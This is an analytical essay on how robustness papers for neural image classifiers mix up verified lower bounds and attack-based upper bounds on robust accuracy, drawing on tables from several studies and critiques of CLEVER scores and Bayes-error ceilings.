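Two papers use "empirical robust accuracy" for opposite bounds on R. Maleki and Adibi use it for the lower bound, the share of inputs that their verifiers prove robust, and shorten it to "robust accuracy" for the rest of the paper. They call R itself "true robust accuracy". *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the upper bound, the share of inputs that withstand the best available attack.

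A reader used to the second meaning would take a verified accuracy of 36% to mean that attacks had broken the other 64% of the images. Maleki and Adibi's wording is ambiguous but not wrong, because they define their terms and state the whole interval, from the verified share to one minus the attack's success rate.

| Source | Name for V | Name for A |
|---|---|---|
| Maleki and Adibi | empirical robust accuracy, then robust accuracy | none (one minus the PGD success rate) |
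| Mangal and colleagues | verified robust accuracy | empirical robust accuracy |
| Mao and colleagues | certified accuracy | adversarial accuracy |
| Dathathri and colleagues | verified accuracy | PGD accuracy |
| Gowal and colleagues | verified or provable accuracy | empirical adversarial accuracy |

"Robust accuracy" on its own is the least informative label, because RobustBench uses it for the result under AutoAttack. When the label is unclear, readers can identify the number from the procedure that produced it, since more computing time can only raise V and only lower A.

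### Defining R but measuring a bound

Mao and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as the share of samples that are adversarially robust, meaning that the network is right at every point within the radius. This is the definition of R, but they compute it with attacks, which gives A.

Their definition of certified accuracy has a similar problem. It counts an input if the network is robust there and some sound verifier certifies this. But a sound and complete verifier with unlimited time would certify every robust input, so the second condition excludes nothing. Taken literally, both definitions describe R, and the two columns of results should be identical, but for the PGD-trained network at 2/255 they are about 0% and 72.41%.

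The paper names its verifier and attacks straight after the definitions, so a careful reader can work out what each column contains. But if someone copies the number and the definition without the procedure, "adversarial accuracy 72.41%" becomes a claim that 72.41% of the images are robust, when the evidence shows only that the figure is somewhere between 0% and 72.41%. Readers can spot this mistake by looking for a definition that says "for all perturbations" followed by an experiment that runs only attacks.

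### Treating "unknown" as "not robust"

An input that no verifier in Maleki and Adibi's cascade can prove robust is "classified as non-robust". This does not affect V, which counts only proofs, but it is misleading about the remaining inputs. On the gradient-trained network at radius 0.1, the cascade proved 88% of the inputs robust, and PGD found adversarial examples for another 10%. The other 2% were classified as non-robust without an adversarial example.

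The label also affects how Maleki and Adibi explain their results. They attribute the fall in average running time at radius 0.25 to clearly non-robust inputs, for which verification stops as soon as any adversarial class succeeds. But the verifier establishes only that its bound on the margin isn't positive, and they explain elsewhere that a loose relaxation can also cause this.

Gowal and colleagues also count unsolved images as attackable, but they say so and state the largest effect this could have. Where their solver could prove nothing useful, they print a dash instead of an error of 100%, which readers could mistake for a finding about the network rather than a failure of the verification. They suggest using the PGD error as a lower bound in these cases.

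Treating "unknown" as unsafe can be a sensible policy once a network is in use. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that run a verifier on each incoming input and decline to answer if it finds no proof. The share of refusals still does not establish how many inputs are vulnerable. An attacker can also make the system less useful by sending inputs that fail the check.

If a paper's verifier is incomplete and its results have only two categories, "robust" and "non-robust", the second category almost certainly includes undecided inputs.

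### Stable answers and correct answers

A network can predict the same wrong label throughout the perturbation set. Mangal and colleagues call a network locally robust at an input if its prediction doesn't change within the radius, whether or not the prediction is correct. They count the input toward verified robust accuracy only if the prediction is also correct.

Maleki and Adibi are unclear about this distinction. Their first equation defines y as the class to which the network gives the highest score, but they soon call the same y the true class. These are the same class only when the network is right. Their worked examples list a true class for each image, so the experiments probably used correct labels, but someone who programmed the equations as printed would measure stability.

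In the earlier example with 1,000 images, suppose the verifier also proves that the network's answer never changes on 90 of the 180 images it misclassifies. The share of images with a stable answer is then 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. This exceeds the attack accuracy of 69%, which reveals the mistake. With only 50 such images, the share would be 66%, and the interval would look normal despite the mistake. The safest test is to confirm that every image misclassified without perturbation counts as unverified.

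A certificate issued during use can only show that the network's answer is stable, because the true label is unknown. Mangal and colleagues prove that if an input passes the check, the network would have given the same answer to the original, unperturbed input. Both answers can still be wrong, so the share of inputs that pass in use can be higher than V.

### Different images in the same table

Dathathri and colleagues mix samples of three sizes in the first row of their main table, which covers the MNIST network trained with the gradient bound. Their own figures come from 500 images, and the other two come from earlier papers that used 1,000 and 10,000 images.

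| Method | Result | Images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 86.4% | 500 |
| New semidefinite solver | 85.2% | 500 |
| Older semidefinite solver | 80% | 1,000 |
| Exact solver with a time limit | 69.2% | 10,000 |

According to the caption, all results use the same 500 images except those from earlier papers, whose sample sizes it doesn't give. Under PGD, this network's accuracy was 86.4% on the 500 images, 85% on the 1,000 and 85.64% on the 10,000. The choice of images therefore probably changes the results by only a percentage point or so, much less than the differences between the verifiers.

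Leaving images out of the denominator can have a much larger effect. With 610 proofs in the 1,000-image example, V is 61%. Dividing by the 820 correctly classified images gives 74.4%, and dividing by the 690 that survived the attacks gives 88.4%. Evaluators can easily make this mistake because they normally run the verifier only on the survivors.

Results from verification contests need the same care. Mangal and colleagues compare the verified accuracies of certified networks with results from the 2021 contest, and mention tools that finish on up to 80% of the problems for one small residual network. This percentage is not V, because a tool also finishes when it finds a counterexample. The proposers may also have selected which problems to include, as proposers did for the CIFAR-100 networks in 2026.

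### Results quoted from earlier papers

Mao and colleagues complain that papers on certified training often compare new results with results quoted from earlier papers, although the verifiers and time limits differ. Verification takes so much computation that few researchers repeat it for other people's networks.

For example, Gowal and colleagues say in their introduction that interval training lowered the verified error on MNIST at radius 0.1 from 3.67% to 2.23%. The 3.67% is the published result for a method by Wong and colleagues, computed with that method's own linear bounds, while the 2.23% comes from an exact solver. The paper also reports the exact solver's result for a network that Gowal and colleagues trained themselves with the older method. The table converts the errors to accuracies.

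| Training | Verifier | V |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, as published | Its own linear bounds | 96.33% |
| Older method, trained again | Exact solver | 96.99% |
| Interval training | Interval bounds | 97.08% |
| Interval training | Exact solver | 97.77% |

The improvement is 1.44 points in that comparison but 0.78 points with the same verifier, so nearly half of it came from the change of verifier or the new training run. Gowal and colleagues were aware of the problem and explain that they chose an exact solver to make the comparison fair. Their conclusion still holds, because PGD reduces the retrained network's accuracy to 97.11%, below the 97.77% proved for the interval-trained network.

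When Mao and colleagues retrained both kinds of network and verified them with the same tools, newer methods lost much of their lead. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the published V for MTL-IBP was 0.52 points higher than for interval training, but the difference in the new results is 0.10 points. Part of this reduction comes from better settings for the older method, so it doesn't measure the verifier's effect alone.

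The best remedy is to download the other network's weights and run one's own verifier on them. If that takes too much computation, the table should at least give the verifier and time limit used for each quoted result.

### Accuracy and error swapped

The same table by Dathathri and colleagues seems to contain a copying mistake. For the second adversarially trained MNIST network, it lists a verified accuracy of 34.4% with an exact solver and credits the figure to earlier work. The network comes from Salman and colleagues, who reported a verified *error* of 34.37% at this radius, so the verified accuracy was 65.63%.

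The new semidefinite solver proved 79.2% of the images robust, so it still gives the better bound, but its lead shrinks from about 45 points to 14. The table itself contained a clue, because linear programming had already proved 33.2% of the images robust for this network, and an exact solver would normally add much more than one point to that.

Zhang and Sun (2024) make a similar slip in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, where they write that an attack's success rate can overestimate robustness. They mean its failure rate, which they had named correctly just before. If attacks succeed on 30% of all inputs, counting those already misclassified as successes, the upper bound on R is 70%.

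### An estimate presented as a bound

Some methods produce a number that is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The best-known is the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an attacker must move an input to change the network's prediction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced it.

The score starts from the Lipschitz bound: if L limits how fast the margin changes near x, no adversarial example lies closer than m(x)/L. Finding a valid L for the region around x is hard, so CLEVER estimates it:

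1. Draw many random points around x, in batches.
2. Compute the length of the margin's gradient at each point, and keep the largest value in each batch.
3. Fit an extreme value distribution, which describes how the maximum of a sample behaves, to these largest values.
4. Use the fitted distribution's upper limit as L, and compute m(x)/L.

If the estimate of L is too small, the distance comes out too large. Suppose an input has one coordinate, x = 0, and the attacker can move it anywhere from −1 to 1. The margin is 1 at x = 0 and falls by 1 per unit in both directions, except in a strip of width 0.0001 that begins at 0.1, where it falls by 10,000 per unit. The margin drops below zero inside that strip, so the attacker needs to move only about 0.1. But 1,000 random points would all miss the strip about 95% of the time. CLEVER would then estimate L as 1 and return a distance of 1, about ten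 times the true distance.

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), Goodfellow pointed out that an attack gives only an upper bound on the distance an attacker needs, while security requires a lower bound, and that CLEVER's estimate of a lower bound is not enough. He also showed that gradient masking causes CLEVER to overestimate this distance. For example, if a network rounds its inputs to a few levels, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the estimate of L is zero and the score is as high as it can be.

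Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They replaced the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, as attackers already did against such defences, and tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. They also derived a version of the score for twice-differentiable networks. The smooth approximation deals with masking that the evaluator knows about, but the method still relies on random samples, so Goodfellow's main objection remains.

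The original paper presented the score as an estimate. The confusion starts when someone reports the share of images whose score exceeds ε as verified accuracy. That share can be above or below R, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on R.

Randomised smoothing also relies on samples, but it controls the chance of error. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. Mangal and colleagues note that its guarantees hold only with a certain probability, which a public leaderboard usually requires to be at least 99.9%. Such a result can serve as a lower bound on the robust accuracy of the classifier that adds the noise and takes the vote, but not on that of the network inside it.

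### One network's V against another's A

We can conclude from these bounds that one network is more robust than another only if the first network's verified lower bound, V, exceeds the second's attack upper bound, A. If one network has a high A and the other has a low V, either could be the more robust.

Papers that make this mistake outright are hard to find, but many tables make it easy for readers to make. Gowal and colleagues list an ImageNet network with adversarial training, for which A is 29.97% and V is a dash. The row below lists a network with interval training, for which V is 6.13% and A is 9.12%. A reader looking for one number per network would compare 29.97% with 6.13% and conclude that adversarial training is nearly five times better. But with no value for V, the first network's R could be anywhere from 0% to 29.97%, so that network could be the less robust of the two.

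Readers can also make the opposite mistake with the same table. If they read the dash as zero and compare only the V column, they would rank interval training first. A single "V to A" column makes both mistakes less likely.

### Ceilings that apply to every classifier

A few papers derive an upper bound on robust accuracy without attacking any network. Zhang and Sun calculate that no classifier can have a certified robust accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10, while the best published result at the time was 62.84%. The attack bound A applies to one network and falls when someone finds a better attack. The 67.49% bound is supposed to hold for all networks and depends on the data and the radius.

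The argument starts from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach when some inputs have no certain label. For example, a photograph that looks like a cat might show the back of a dog. If an input has a 90% chance of belonging to its most likely class, even the best classifier is wrong about it 10% of the time.

Let u be the share of inputs with an uncertain label. Zhang and Sun count none of these as robust, so robust accuracy is at most 1 − u. With K classes, the most likely class always has a probability of at least 1/K, so an uncertain input adds at most 1 − 1/K to the Bayes error β. This gives

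u ≥ β × K/(K − 1).

With ten classes and a Bayes error of 9%, at least 10% of the inputs are uncertain and the ceiling is at most 90%. Inputs close to an uncertain one can't count as robust either, so the ceiling falls as the radius grows.

This definition is stricter than the usual test, which compares the network's answers around x only with the label of x. If an image is a cat in nine cases out of ten, a network that answers "cat" throughout the perturbation set passes the usual test in those nine cases but never counts as robust under the stricter definition. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that certified accuracy under the usual test can therefore exceed their first ceiling, and they derive a second ceiling for that test.

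The ceiling of 67.49% is probably too low. It appears alongside 62.84%, the published result for SABR at 2/255, so it presumably refers to that radius. The best RobustBench network has an attack accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, where robustness is harder to achieve. If the ceiling were correct, AutoAttack would have missed adversarial examples for at least 7.8% of the test images. That is possible, but the stronger attacks of Scionis and colleagues lowered AutoAttack's results by at most half a percentage point in the usual ℓ∞ test.

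The weak step is probably Zhang and Sun's estimate of the data distribution. They use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability on each known image and adds the bumps up. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the method is unreliable in that many dimensions. Where bumps from different classes overlap, the estimate treats labels as uncertain when they may not be.

Direct measurements suggest that the classes are well separated. Maleki and Adibi cite a distance of about 0.212 between CIFAR-10 training images and their nearest neighbours from other classes, and about 0.737 for MNIST. Two perturbation sets of radius 8/255 can overlap only if their centres are within 0.063 of each other. Contrary to Zhang and Sun, Mangal and colleagues argue that a classifier can in principle be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust if differently labelled inputs are always at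 least 2ε apart. Separation in a training set doesn't prove that all possible images are separated, but it is better evidence than the density estimate.

### Which number should decide between models

Researchers disagree about which bound to use when the intervals overlap and someone has to choose a network.

Mangal and colleagues prefer verified accuracy because a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a new attack can overturn a choice based on accuracy under attack, A. They prove that a network's accuracy on perturbed inputs is at least its verified accuracy on the original distribution, however the attacker chooses perturbations within the radius. The proof assumes that differently labelled inputs are at least 2ε apart and that true labels don't change within the radius. The guarantee is for the whole population, so verified accuracy measured on a test set also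 needs an allowance for sampling error.

They don't recommend judging every existing network this way. They think certification is useful mainly when training prepares the network for the verifier, and they call research that only verifies already trained networks too narrow. They also concede that incomplete verifiers underestimate robustness, that training for such a verifier may make a network less accurate and less robust, and that few people use certified defences in practice.

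They hope that better training will remove these drawbacks. They cite a proof that, for any data with the required separation, some function is perfectly accurate and robust, and a simple Lipschitz bound gives the exact distance from every point to its decision boundary. But they admit that the proof doesn't show how to train such a network, and that the network would need more capacity than one that is robust but not easy to certify.

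Dathathri and colleagues argue against requiring networks to suit a verifier. Some training methods produce networks that withstand attacks but are hard to verify, and companies often can't change the complex training procedures of large models. In some applications, the allowed perturbations are defined by a second network, for example one that generates realistic changes in lighting, which may not suit the verifier either. They conclude that verifiers should improve until they can handle ordinary networks. Until then, ranking networks by V penalises a network for the verifier's weakness.

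The problem is most serious for large models. Ranking by V would place the best RobustBench network below SortNet, but that order is right only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples on more than a third of the test images. For a model too large to verify, only A from strong and adaptive attacks is informative, and choosing a model by A is reasonable if the developers can retest and replace it when a better attack appears.

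V is the better criterion when a successful attack would do serious harm and nobody could correct the system in time. The choice of criterion will also influence what developers build. Ranking by A rewards networks that happen to defeat the standard attacks, including networks with masked gradients. The best protection against this is to design attacks for the particular network. Ranking by V rewards networks that are easy to verify, even if they are less accurate on unperturbed images. Publishing that accuracy next to both bounds makes the problem visible.
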